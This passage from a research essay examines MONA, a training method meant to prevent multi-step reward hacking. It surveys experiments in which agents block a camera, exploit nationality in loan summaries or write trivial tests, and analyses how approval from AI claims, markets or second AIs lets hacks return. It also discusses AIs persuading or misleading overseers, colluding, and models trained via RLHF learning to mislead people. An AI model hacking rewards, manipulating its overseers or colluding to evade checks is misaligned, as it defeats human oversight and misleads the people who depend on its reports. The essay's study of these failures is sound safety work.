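The last setting is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera that watches the hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses a hundredth of a point for every move. The game ends when the camera sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can first block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole.

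Here Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by working out the best way to do the task as intended, and then how many points an agent following it could still expect from each position. The MONA agent, which optimised one move at a time with this approval, pushed in one box. Agents that optimised over more moves learned to block the camera.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval. The one-move agent then failed more often, and agents needed to look further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, though, agents with some intermediate horizon did well without blocking the camera. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to achieve anything, but they blocked the camera less than agents with very unreliable approval did. In another test, training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it to stop. This suggests that MONA can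 correct hacks an agent has already learned as well as steer it away from new ones.

Another experiment, which used auctions, was inconclusive. Two agents bid in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it, and Farquhar and colleagues left it out of their main results.

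### When approval came from simulated outcomes

An overseer who finds it hard to judge a step in advance might simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. They passed each summary to an unchanged copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the score of its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step.

The hacking returned. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that led the copy to base decisions on nationality. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, because the copy made the decision, but it could influence the copy. In the diagram, an arrow now ran from the later decision to the approval, so the agent again had an incentive to control that decision.

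Joan would recognise this as approval by checking. Her simulation was useful for deciding on an existing order, but it would be a poor source of approval for training, because an AI would learn to do whatever made the simulation come out well. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its outcome, even a simulated one.

### Approval from a trained program

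People can't score every move an agent makes in training, so developers would normally train a program to predict people's approval. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tried this in the camera setting in a single-author preprint, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move belongs to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belongs to the hack. The approval for a move was the first classifier's probability minus the second's.

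In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. With the ideal, calculated approval, it did so 99.9% of the time. In that comparison, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time.

These numbers come from very different amounts of training, so comparing them doesn't reliably measure how much MONA loses when approval becomes imperfect. Heath took the 99.9% from data released by Farquhar and colleagues, which covers runs of about a million steps. The 11.9% comes from a single run of 1,536 steps, roughly 650 times shorter. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may only mean that the agent hadn't learned much. Longer training could bring back the agent's competence, the hacking, or both.

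The design also departs from MONA's purpose, which was to work when the overseer can't detect hacks, because its classifier needs examples that somebody has labelled as hacks. So the preprint gives other researchers a way to test learned approval, but little evidence yet about how well it works.

### What the experiments show about human understanding

Approval in these experiments was automated. Copies of a language model scored the tests and the loan summaries, a calculation provided the approval in the camera game, and classifiers provided it in Heath's work. Farquhar and colleagues describe their approvals as an overseer's predictions of how useful an action will be, and write that the overseer approves an action only to the extent that she can see why it helps.

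That description overstates what the model did when it scored the programming tests. It was told to decide whether each test was valid and correct. It had no reason to consider whether ten tests of the same sorted list would help anyone write a sorting program, and it gave those tests good scores. The ordinary runs and the MONA runs used the same scores, so the scores can't explain why the ordinary agent hacked and the MONA agent didn't. The difference arose because MONA didn't pass the reward for the program back to the tests.

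This is good evidence for the myopic half of MONA. An approver that understands very little can prevent a multi-step hack, provided that its approval doesn't depend on outcomes. But it is hardly any evidence that training on people's approval would keep an agent to strategies that people understand, because anyone watching the grid in the camera game could have explained the hack. To test that, researchers would need human overseers and an agent able to find strategies beyond them. They could then give the overseers similar cases, as the second district did for Peter, and see whether the overseers could predict what the agent's method would do.

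The camera game suggests one way poor understanding could matter. Agents with less accurate approval had to look further ahead to do the task, and looking further ahead also led agents to block the camera. A developer whose overseers understood little might find that an agent trained to look only one step ahead performs poorly, and be tempted to lengthen the horizon. Each extension would bring the method closer to ordinary training. This is an inference from a toy game in which the approval errors were random, whereas a person who misunderstands a method makes the same mistake repeatedly, and an agent could learn to rely on it.

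### Persuasion within one step

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves some problems unsolved. Theorem 3.1 includes approval among the things the agent has an incentive to control, so an agent can gain by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. MONA has no effect on a chatbot that agrees with its user to win a better rating, because this takes only one reply.

In the invented figures for the utility, the new timesheet lost to the survey because Ruth saw no use in it. If the AI added a note persuading her that the change would improve matters by more than 2 points, the timesheet would win. The agent would then be changing the timesheet for Ruth's approval in week 1, not for the 12 points in week 2, but the change would still open the loophole. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer judges it, and they acknowledge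 that this can make single-step hacking more likely. An overseer who wants to approve by understanding needs such explanations when she can't work out the reason for herself, but they are also where the AI can most easily mislead her.

Byrnes expects this to happen gradually under Karnofsky's version. At first the AI would explain clearly why it proposed a step. Its explanations would then become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors couldn't check them. He still accepts Karnofsky's reply that an AI that makes its proposals look better than they are is far less dangerous than one that manipulates people into helping it escape.

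As a remedy, Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones, but they call this a pragmatic argument and don't know how short the steps would have to be for an AI that far surpasses people. A single action may also be hard to judge. The AI proposed its whole pump order at once. If the utility used the hours logged in the quarter as the immediate reward for that order, leaving the most worn pumps until after the quarter would be a single-step hack, and Ruth would still have to find it under MONA.

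## Which kinds of trust the training argument can bear

Training requires thousands of verdicts, and no utility has enough people like Ruth to give them all. An overseer who can't judge every step will want to rely on somebody or something else. Whether the safety argument still holds depends on what determines her approval in place of her own judgement.

In the two-week example, the AI can spend week 1 leaving everything as it is, surveying the pumps for wear, or changing the timesheet so that it can hide repairs in week 2. Suppose the utility keeps MONA's rule that no reward passes back from week 2 to week 1, and changes only the source of the approval. The figures in the table are invented. Each is the reward for week 1 plus the approval, and training favours the option with the highest figure in each row. Leaving everything alone doesn't count as a proposal, so it earns nothing from an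 overseer who rewards proposals.

| Source of the approval | Leave everything as it is | Survey the pumps | Change the timesheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who asks why the step would help | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The AI's own claim, up to 10 points | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| The AI's past successes, worth 3 points to any proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The results of the same step on earlier occasions | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| A forecast of week 2 by people who see the loophole | 5 | 6 | 11 |
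| A forecast of week 2 by people who miss the loophole | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The AI learns to survey the pumps in only two of these cases, and in one of them only because the forecasters missed something.

### Trust in the AI that proposed the method

Suppose Martin gives a step as many points as the AI claims it is worth. The AI's reward is then rᴵ + c, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and c is the AI's claim. The AI produces the claim along with the step, so training pushes c to the limit of 10 for every proposal. Every proposal then gets the same approval, and the timesheet wins because it costs less in week 1 than the survey. Martin can't reject a harmful method, because his approval drops only if the AI claims less, and training has taught the AI not to.

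Martin may have had good reason to trust the AI before training. If it recommended 90% of sound methods and 20% of unsound ones, a recommendation was evidence that a method was sound. But Martin approves whatever the AI recommends, so training on his approval rewards every recommendation, whether or not the method is sound, and never rewards silence. Training therefore moves both rates towards 100%, at which point a recommendation gives Martin no information.

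He could take points away whenever a claim turned out to be false, but he wouldn't find out until week 2, so the reward for week 1 would depend on what happened in week 2. If he penalised only the falsehoods he could spot in advance, he would run into a problem that Karnofsky (2022) describes in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*: it isn't clear how to train an AI to give honest answers instead of answers that seem honest to the best human judges. If the AI gives reasons and Ruth compares them with the wiring plan, the approval depends on her comparison and not on the AI's claim.

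### Trust in its record

Martin's record of 40 successes describes the AI as a whole. If he freezes that record before training starts and gives every proposal 3 points because of it, the results of training don't affect the reward. The AI still has nothing to gain in week 1 from what it could do in week 2. But the approval is the same for every proposal, so it reflects no foresight, and the timesheet again beats the survey because it costs less. Martin has kept MONA's myopic optimization but lost the non-myopic approval that was supposed to tell good plans from bad ones.

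Martin might adjust his trust in the AI according to its results as training goes on. Under MONA, the AI would still have no reason to build a good reputation, because training doesn't credit a step with the approval that later steps receive. But Martin still couldn't tell one proposal from another.

A more careful overseer would keep a separate record for each kind of step, and give surveys and timesheet changes as many points as each had brought in the following week in the past. But once the AI has tried the new timesheet a few times by chance, the record shows that it brings in 12 points in week 2, and the overseer carries those points back to week 1 by hand. The totals become 5, 6 and 11, the same as in ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA has no benefit if an overseer observes the final reward and does the calculation that ordinary training would do. They also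 exclude several automatic ways of scoring steps, because those calculate the scores from what happened afterwards.

An overseer could do this without meaning to. If a rater notices that a certain kind of step tends to turn out well and scores it higher for that reason, the reward again depends on results.

Ruth also learns from results. She knows about seals, for example, from pumps that leaked. What she learned before the AI's training does no harm, because it includes no results of this AI's actions. What she learns during training could do harm. Suppose the AI changes the timesheet and the logged hours fall. If Ruth notices only that they fell, she will approve the change next time, as Martin would. If she finds out that the crew now logs repairs as renewal, she will refuse it. So results can safely change her approval only if she works out how they came about. The MONA experiments didn't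 test this, because their approvers learned nothing during training.

### Trust in an independent specialist

A manager who knows nothing about pumps could ask Ruth for her scores and pass them on unchanged, trusting her understanding. The AI's reward is the same as if Ruth had given it, so a step earns foresight points only if she can see how it would help. The safety argument still holds with this kind of trust, provided that Ruth judges by reasons and wants what the manager wants.

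Farquhar and colleagues discuss this arrangement in a list of six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether a step would help her finish the task herself. The second is slightly less safe, but they think it is often the right choice. Here she judges how useful the step is if the AI carries on, without seeing what it does. In the third, she delegates to a "more powerful predictor", such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on the answer. The last three use, in order, simulated outcomes with the overseer acting, simulated outcomes with the AI acting, and real outcomes.

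Delegation allows the AI more strategies, because its plans need to make sense only to the predictor. But it also creates a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on the overseer's behalf may have different aims. Farquhar and colleagues apply this to their loan experiment, in which an AI summarises applications and isn't supposed to use nationality. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then give the summary high approval and unknowingly reward the hack.

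The same can happen at the utility if it uses a market to predict how much reward week 2 will bring. If nobody in the market sees what the new timesheet makes possible, traders expect 5 points after it, the same as if the AI had done nothing, and the survey wins. If one trader who used to be an accountant spots the loophole and bets on 12, the price rises and the timesheet wins. Better information therefore makes the market's approval worse. Because traders earn money for correct forecasts, they have a reason to find the loophole but no reason to point out that it is a loophole.

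David Lindner, who worked on MONA, discussed this problem in a 2025 podcast interview with Filan. The danger is an overseer who foresees the high reward but not the improper means by which the AI would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward, or who foresees both the reward and the improper means, does no harm. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up a program or a company to pursue some target. The overseer reads the target and correctly expects the company to meet it, but can't tell how. Lindner replied that she would in effect be bringing the outcome reward forward, and that he had no general recipe for designing approval that avoids this.

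The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection to myopic training in 2020. In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The reader approves the paragraph because she predicts that the book will sell, but the book is propaganda in favour of AI. Lindner accepted that an AI could in principle learn to exploit this. He thought it unlikely when a single person thinks a plan through, because someone who can predict the result that well will usually also see how the plan leads to it. He agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

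A good specialist could therefore give bad approval if the overseer asks her the wrong question. Ruth might foresee the timesheet's effect and report it accurately if asked to predict next quarter's figures, but she would have nothing to say in the step's favour if asked why it would help anyone look after pumps. A bonus for low logged hours could affect her approval in the same way as the wrong question. She would also lose some of her independence if she learned about the proposals only from the AI's summaries, since her scores would then depend partly on what the AI told her. MONA doesn't remove the AI's incentive to persuade her.

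### Trust in a second AI

If a second AI scores the steps, all the questions the manager had to ask about Ruth apply to that AI instead, including whether it judges by reasons or forecasts the reward, and what its own training rewarded. The language-model experiments with MONA used this setup, with unchanged copies of the model supplying the approval.

Filan asked why a MONA agent in the programming experiment wouldn't write trivial tests, which the copy ought to have accepted as valid and correct. Lindner answered that training would not have pushed the agent towards them, and that the copy probably favoured tests that covered more cases, even though its instructions didn't mention coverage. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought the copy was a fair model of a human who has a rough sense that ten identical tests are odd. If he is right, part of the protection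 came from a preference nobody had asked for, and another AI model might have a harmful one.

A second AI may also share the first one's errors. If both learned from repair logs in which earlier crews had booked some repairs as renewal, the new timesheet would look like normal practice to both. An occasional error matters more in training than in a single decision, because training makes any harmful step that gets through more common. Suppose the second AI wrongly approves 1% of harmful steps. If the first AI tries 1,000 different harmful steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

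MONA limits the damage because the first AI isn't rewarded for harm that a step causes later. It learns to do whatever the second AI overrates most, which may be useless rather than harmful. Heath's experiments with trained approvers are consistent with this, but the runs were too short to be strong evidence.

The best argument for a second AI is that it may notice what people can't. Karnofsky points out that it could catch the first AI lying without being better than humans at everything, as long as it had the same unusual abilities that let the first AI find the opportunity. He proposes using many AIs with different capabilities and incentives to check one another, but warns that they might make deals in which one gives up reward to keep people deceived and another repays it later. If two AIs disagree, a person has to decide between them, which may be no easier than judging the original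 method. Karnofsky thinks that many disputes nobody could settle would at least be good evidence that something was seriously wrong.

A second AI is much safer as a source of objections than as a source of approval. Suppose the utility sets the approval to the lower of two scores, Ruth's and the second AI's. If the second AI is wrong, the utility may lose a good method, but it never rewards a step for a benefit Ruth couldn't see. Karnofsky similarly suggests that a single warning from an AI that raises very few false alarms could be enough to catch a threat, even when people can't judge the dispute themselves.

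### Approval that only has to ignore results

Karnofsky's rule requires only that the consequences of the AI's actions stay out of the training signal, which is a reason to think that much of this is too strict. Martin's fixed record, a market that closes its bets before the AI acts, and a second AI that scores each step in advance all obey the rule without anyone having to understand the AI's methods.

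The rule still protects people from hacks that no approver foresaw, which are the hardest to deal with in any other way. For example, the market traders who missed the loophole didn't understand what the timesheet could do, but their approval still led the AI to choose the survey.

But a forecast can get closer and closer to the result. If the market predicts week 2 perfectly, the totals are again 5, 6 and 11, although no one has looked at an outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for a step equals the reward that the best possible strategy would go on to earn after it, the MONA agent learns the best possible strategy for the reward as written. They present this as proof that MONA can in principle find an optimal strategy for any task. But when the reward is flawed, the best strategy for it may be the hack.

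So approval that ignores results is enough to support the claim that the AI has no reason to set up later gains for itself. Farquhar and colleagues also claim that people will understand the AI's long-term plans, which holds only if somebody in the chain approves a step only when they can see why it would help. Karnofsky doesn't rely solely on approval that ignores results either. In his 2022 post he treats legibility, meaning that an AI actively helps people understand its reasoning, as a separate property to train for. He would also take some work that had already passed as safe and examine it with a hundred times the usual effort.

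### What requiring understanding costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will not learn very good strategies that people can't understand. They write that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people didn't foresee what it would achieve.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example makes the loss look larger than it is. Lee Sedol didn't treat AlphaGo's move as a blunder but thought hard about it. Commentators found it strange, but some seemed to see the point once it was on the board. Filan expects a strong amateur would have rated the move low, while a top professional at the time might have rated it high. AI programs have also overturned some of what players believed about openings, where a person may need to look ten moves ahead, in a game that usually lasts about 200, before a strange move makes sense. Lindner added that a panel of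 experts who debated each move might approve Move 37, so that an agent could learn it.

This fits a theorem that Farquhar and colleagues prove about imitation. If Ruth could accurately estimate how the rest of the job would go if she took over after any given step, an agent trained by MONA on those estimates would do at least as well, measured by the reward, as one that copied her perfectly. At each point it would pick the step she rates highest, from options that include the step she would have taken. It would do better wherever she could recognise a good step that she wouldn't have thought of. Lindner likewise finds, when he advises students, that judging a research proposal is much easier than coming up with one.

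But these estimates measure how useful a step is if Ruth carries on from it. Move 37 proved useful about a hundred moves later, after AlphaGo had played many more moves of its own. If a human had taken over right after it, the stone might never have been useful. A method that depends on follow-up only the AI can carry out would get a low score even from an honest and careful approver.

To find out how much this matters, Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and seeing how far the program gets beyond that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it. The experiment would show how much an agent can gain from evaluators weaker than itself, in a game where anyone can measure the agent's true strength.

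Byrnes doubts that an AI trained in this way could get anything significant done. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. The email may be an excellent idea, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the design to see that. She would also have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals, most of them pointless, because the AI is trained to get her approval and not to make the aeroplane fly. Byrnes thinks steps meant to find something out will be affected most, since their value depends on what the project doesn't yet know. At the utility, by contrast, Ruth approved the survey because its use was obvious.

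Some people who accept that a lot would be lost reply that organisations already accept such losses with people. Companies make their most capable employees explain themselves to managers who know less, even though they lose a lot of work this way, because they think the alternative is worse. Byrnes doesn't think the comparison holds, because even an employee who has to justify every step cares about being able to do her job next week. The human case may show that institutions will tolerate large losses, but it isn't evidence of how large the losses would be with AI.

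How the developer divides the work also affects how much the agent can do and how much oversight it needs. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible without letting the AI do irreversible harm within it. Instead of letting an agent work for a day and judging the result, an overseer might let it work for an hour and judge whether its approach is a good one. The agent can use whatever it finds out within that hour, and the overseer has fewer steps to judge than with shorter steps. Overseers can also take longer to approve a step than the AI takes to choose it. Farquhar and colleagues allow an entire research project on a single step, as long as the researchers don't look at what the step led to in the world. The agent could then still learn some strategies that nobody understands at first, though this would take time and money.

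Requiring understanding may have no downside when nobody can wait for results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as tasks for which developers have no outcomes to train on. An AI that gives advice about the next thirty years can get feedback now only from people's judgement of its reasoning.

Otherwise, the decision depends on how much damage bad methods do. Suppose the AI finds 100 methods that nobody can explain. Of these, 95 save 100 crew hours each a year, and the other five each do damage that takes 1,000 hours to repair. Accepting them all gains 9,500 hours and loses 5,000, so a rule that requires understanding leaves the utility 4,500 hours worse off. If each repair takes 3,000 hours, the same rule saves 5,500 hours. The policies break even at 1,900 hours per repair.

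The utility wouldn't know these numbers, and training changes them. An AI that optimises an imperfect reward looks for whatever scores well, so bad methods can be much more common among those it settles on than among randomly chosen methods. On the other hand, Farquhar and colleagues held back from recommending MONA in early 2025 because AI systems could still do only limited harm.

### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

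Medicine has long accepted methods that nobody understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the ethicist London (2019) uses this history to argue that doctors should care more about whether an AI is accurate than about whether it can explain itself. He writes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". *The Deception of Certainty*, a critical reply, recounts his argument that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they act. Other treatments were based on causal theories that turned out to be wrong. London therefore thinks that carefully gathered evidence of what works is more reliable than theories that claim to explain it.

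This counts against Ruth as well as for the AI. Her theory that power lines make the pumps fail together could be false, while a trial on half the network would show whether the new order saves hours. If doctors had insisted on understanding how lithium works, patients would have gone without it. Some writers think that a preference for explainable medical AI could be a "lethal prejudice" if it makes the systems less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against that charge.

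Several replies to London concern what doctors and patients are owed. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* agrees that a doctor's brain is a black box too, but points out that a patient can talk with the doctor and question the decision. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts that medical knowledge is incomplete and argues that a fair procedure for allocating medical resources still has to be explainable. These are good reasons to want explanations in a hospital. But a utility planning a crew's route has no patient to whom it owes an explanation, so these reasons don't settle whether it may use an order that it doesn't understand.

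For an AI that proposes methods, the more important point is that a medical trial tests the treatment itself, so its result counts the same whoever invented the treatment. In the terms used for the pumps, this is approval by checking. A regulator should not approve a drug because the manufacturer says it works, or because the manufacturer's last 40 drugs did. So London's argument supports Joan, if she tests the finished order before the crew uses it, but not Martin, who trusts the proposer and its record.

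It doesn't support using Joan's test as the reward. A lithium tablet has the same effects whether or not anyone is running a trial, whereas an AI trained on trial results changes until it does well in the trial. If the trial lasts 90 days, training favours orders that put trouble off until after day 90. Choosing among many versions has a similar but milder effect. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a trial by luck and a developer tries 20 useless versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

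The medical argument therefore applies to a method that no longer changes and is tested on something its training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues got this kind of evidence from the separate tests in the programming experiment, which the agent had never seen. If they had then trained the agent on those tests, they would have needed new ones to find out whether it had improved.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate, after-the-fact explanation of a black-box system can help doctors understand how it behaves and make doctors and AI more accurate together. This seems right when a separate program produces the explanation and its makers judge the explanation by how well it predicts the system's behaviour. But if the AI that proposes the treatment also writes the explanation, and is rewarded whenever the doctor accepts its advice, training will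 favour explanations that win acceptance, and the doctor will find it harder to tell when to refuse.

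## When approval feels like understanding but is trust

A doctor who accepts an AI's treatment after reading its explanation would probably say she understands the treatment. People misjudge their understanding even of much simpler things. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the way 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people's ratings were lower after they tried to explain the items than before.

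Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have also found it in experts and children.

One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People can then mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. A crew member who has followed the new pump order for a month knows which pump comes next, and may feel that he understands the order.

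People may also mistake knowledge they could easily look up or get from an AI for their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the illusion could grow if they overestimate what the source knows or take its shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a conjecture, but it describes how an overseer could approve a method on trust without noticing. Suppose Martin reads the AI's explanation of the pump order and finds that it makes sense, but doesn't check it against anything else. He would now say he approves because he understands why the order works, though he would still be trusting the AI.

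### Explanations that made people agree

An AI's explanation helps an overseer judge its advice if she accepts more of the good advice or less of the bad. Many early experiments couldn't show this because the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have looked like a success. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%.

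Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's verdict. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations, condensing a test-preparation book's arguments for the right answers and writing similar ones for the wrong options. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants could therefore read a competent argument for it.

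On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they reached 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. With highlighted words as well, they reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. Bansal and colleagues compared the cases where the AI was right with those where it was wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

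On the book reviews, however, the explanation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided. The participants learned the right answer after every review, so they may have seen obvious mistakes and stopped relying on the AI. An overseer can't count on mistakes being obvious in a method nobody has used before.

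The researchers also tried showing evidence for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't rise significantly; people can have a reason to doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

### Why similar cases helped more than lists of features

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with an AI. Half guessed from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. They first judged 16 cases alone and then the same cases with the AI's prediction, which was wrong in six.

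For eight cases, the explanation listed or highlighted the features that had most influenced the AI's prediction, such as age or the word "university". For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's predictions and the true answers for both.

| | Alone | With features | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

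With similar cases, people did better than they had alone and better than the AI, which would have scored 62.5% by itself. Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory because the sample was small, and they cite an earlier experiment in which examples worked less well than features. Across both tasks, people who had been right on their own also switched to the AI's wrong answer less often with similar cases (14 of 38 times) than with features (18 of 31 times).

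Participants' remarks help explain the difference. One complained that the highlighting made them "think less", and another admitted to scanning the colours instead of reading. In ten cases, a participant switched away from the right profession after seeing features, and in four of these they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. A list of features shows people how the AI weighed someone's age, but they can only judge whether that weight is sensible if they already know how age affects pay.

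A similar case comes with its true answer, which doesn't depend on the AI. One participant rejected the AI's guess of "teacher" because the biography resembled two others that also mentioned sophisticated art venues, and both of those people were professors. That participant had learned something about biographies. Others stopped believing the AI about this biography because it had been wrong about both similar ones. They had learned something about the AI, as Martin would if he kept a separate record for orders like the one in front of him. So the similar cases may have improved people's trust as much as their understanding. A new method may have no similar case whose outcome anybody knows.

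### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from "Theta", an invented AI. Theta was wrong half the time, but the participants didn't know this. ChatGPT had written explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to every question. A response could include an explanation, links to three outside sources, both, or neither. The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with Theta.

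| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when neither came with an explanation, probably because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both. Participants rated the justification for explained answers at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. An explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask Theta something next, from 71% to 28% after right answers.

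Since half of Theta's answers were right, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an answer was right when a participant agreed with it. This was 78.2 / (78.2 + 82.8), or about 49%, with an explanation alone, and about 52% with sources alone. On questions this hard, sources restored only a little of the participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants still agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions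 themselves.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. This gap may be partly because people who open sources are more careful anyway. Unopened links could still make an answer seem better, and several participants wrote that answers seemed more credible simply because they came with sources. Those people trusted Theta because its answers looked checkable.

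### Reasoning on display

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps, before they answer, and products often show users all of it or a summary. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that showing it encourages people to defer. They report no experiment of their own and rely on argument and other people's studies.

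The steps an AI shows read like a person's deliberation, although they need not match the computation that produced the answer. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, nine of 16 people who used ChatGPT took its explanations to show, at least to some degree, how it had arrived at its answers. Lack and colleagues think this resemblance to deliberation makes an AI look able to reason, and therefore like something one could defer to. But people defer when they also think the other party knows better, and computers' reputation for precision encourages them to think this about AI. Lack and colleagues explicitly don't claim that showing the steps always increases deference.

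The evidence they cite comes mostly from medicine. In one study, some doctors who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts said "the model must know something I don't". They let the AI's verdict replace their own reasons when those reasons should have made them suspicious. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

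Lack and colleagues add that even a perfectly honest account of how an AI reached a wrong answer may not lead the reader to reject that answer. They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking AI models to justify their answers to users. That seems too strong for an overseer who has to approve new methods, since even Ruth can't always find the reason alone. Kim and colleagues' results suggest giving her something she can check, and their figures on unopened sources suggest making sure she checks it.

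### Hard decisions and long series of them

The methods an overseer needs most help with are the hardest to check. In a doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people guessed professions from biographies. Zhang counted a biography as difficult if participants disagreed about it. On the easy ones, highlighted words made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlighting tended to make people follow wrong advice more. Zhang's explanation is that on an easy question people already know the answer, or have an idea of it, and can compare it with the AI's. On a hard question they have little to go on except the recommendation.

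In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated difficulty from the electrical brain activity of 34 people. The participants also relied on the AI less appropriately when the decisions were harder, and the explanations had no significant effect.

Zhang's team gave 47 people 50 decisions, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Both groups followed wrong advice more often and decided faster as they went on. Airline pilots whom Zhang interviewed said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also refused to question each of its recommendations, because that would burden them more than the AI helped. An overseer whose approvals train an AI may have to give thousands of them, so she has reason to be concerned about both blind trust and the burden of questioning every recommendation.

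### When the AI is rewarded for convincing people

In all these experiments the explanations stayed the same whether or not they convinced anyone, but training changes that. Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to get high scores from a reward model trained on people's judgements of its responses.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affected the people judging. Their models were small and are now old. One answered questions about long texts by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers recruited 35 people, who had the text in front of them and three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct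 verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

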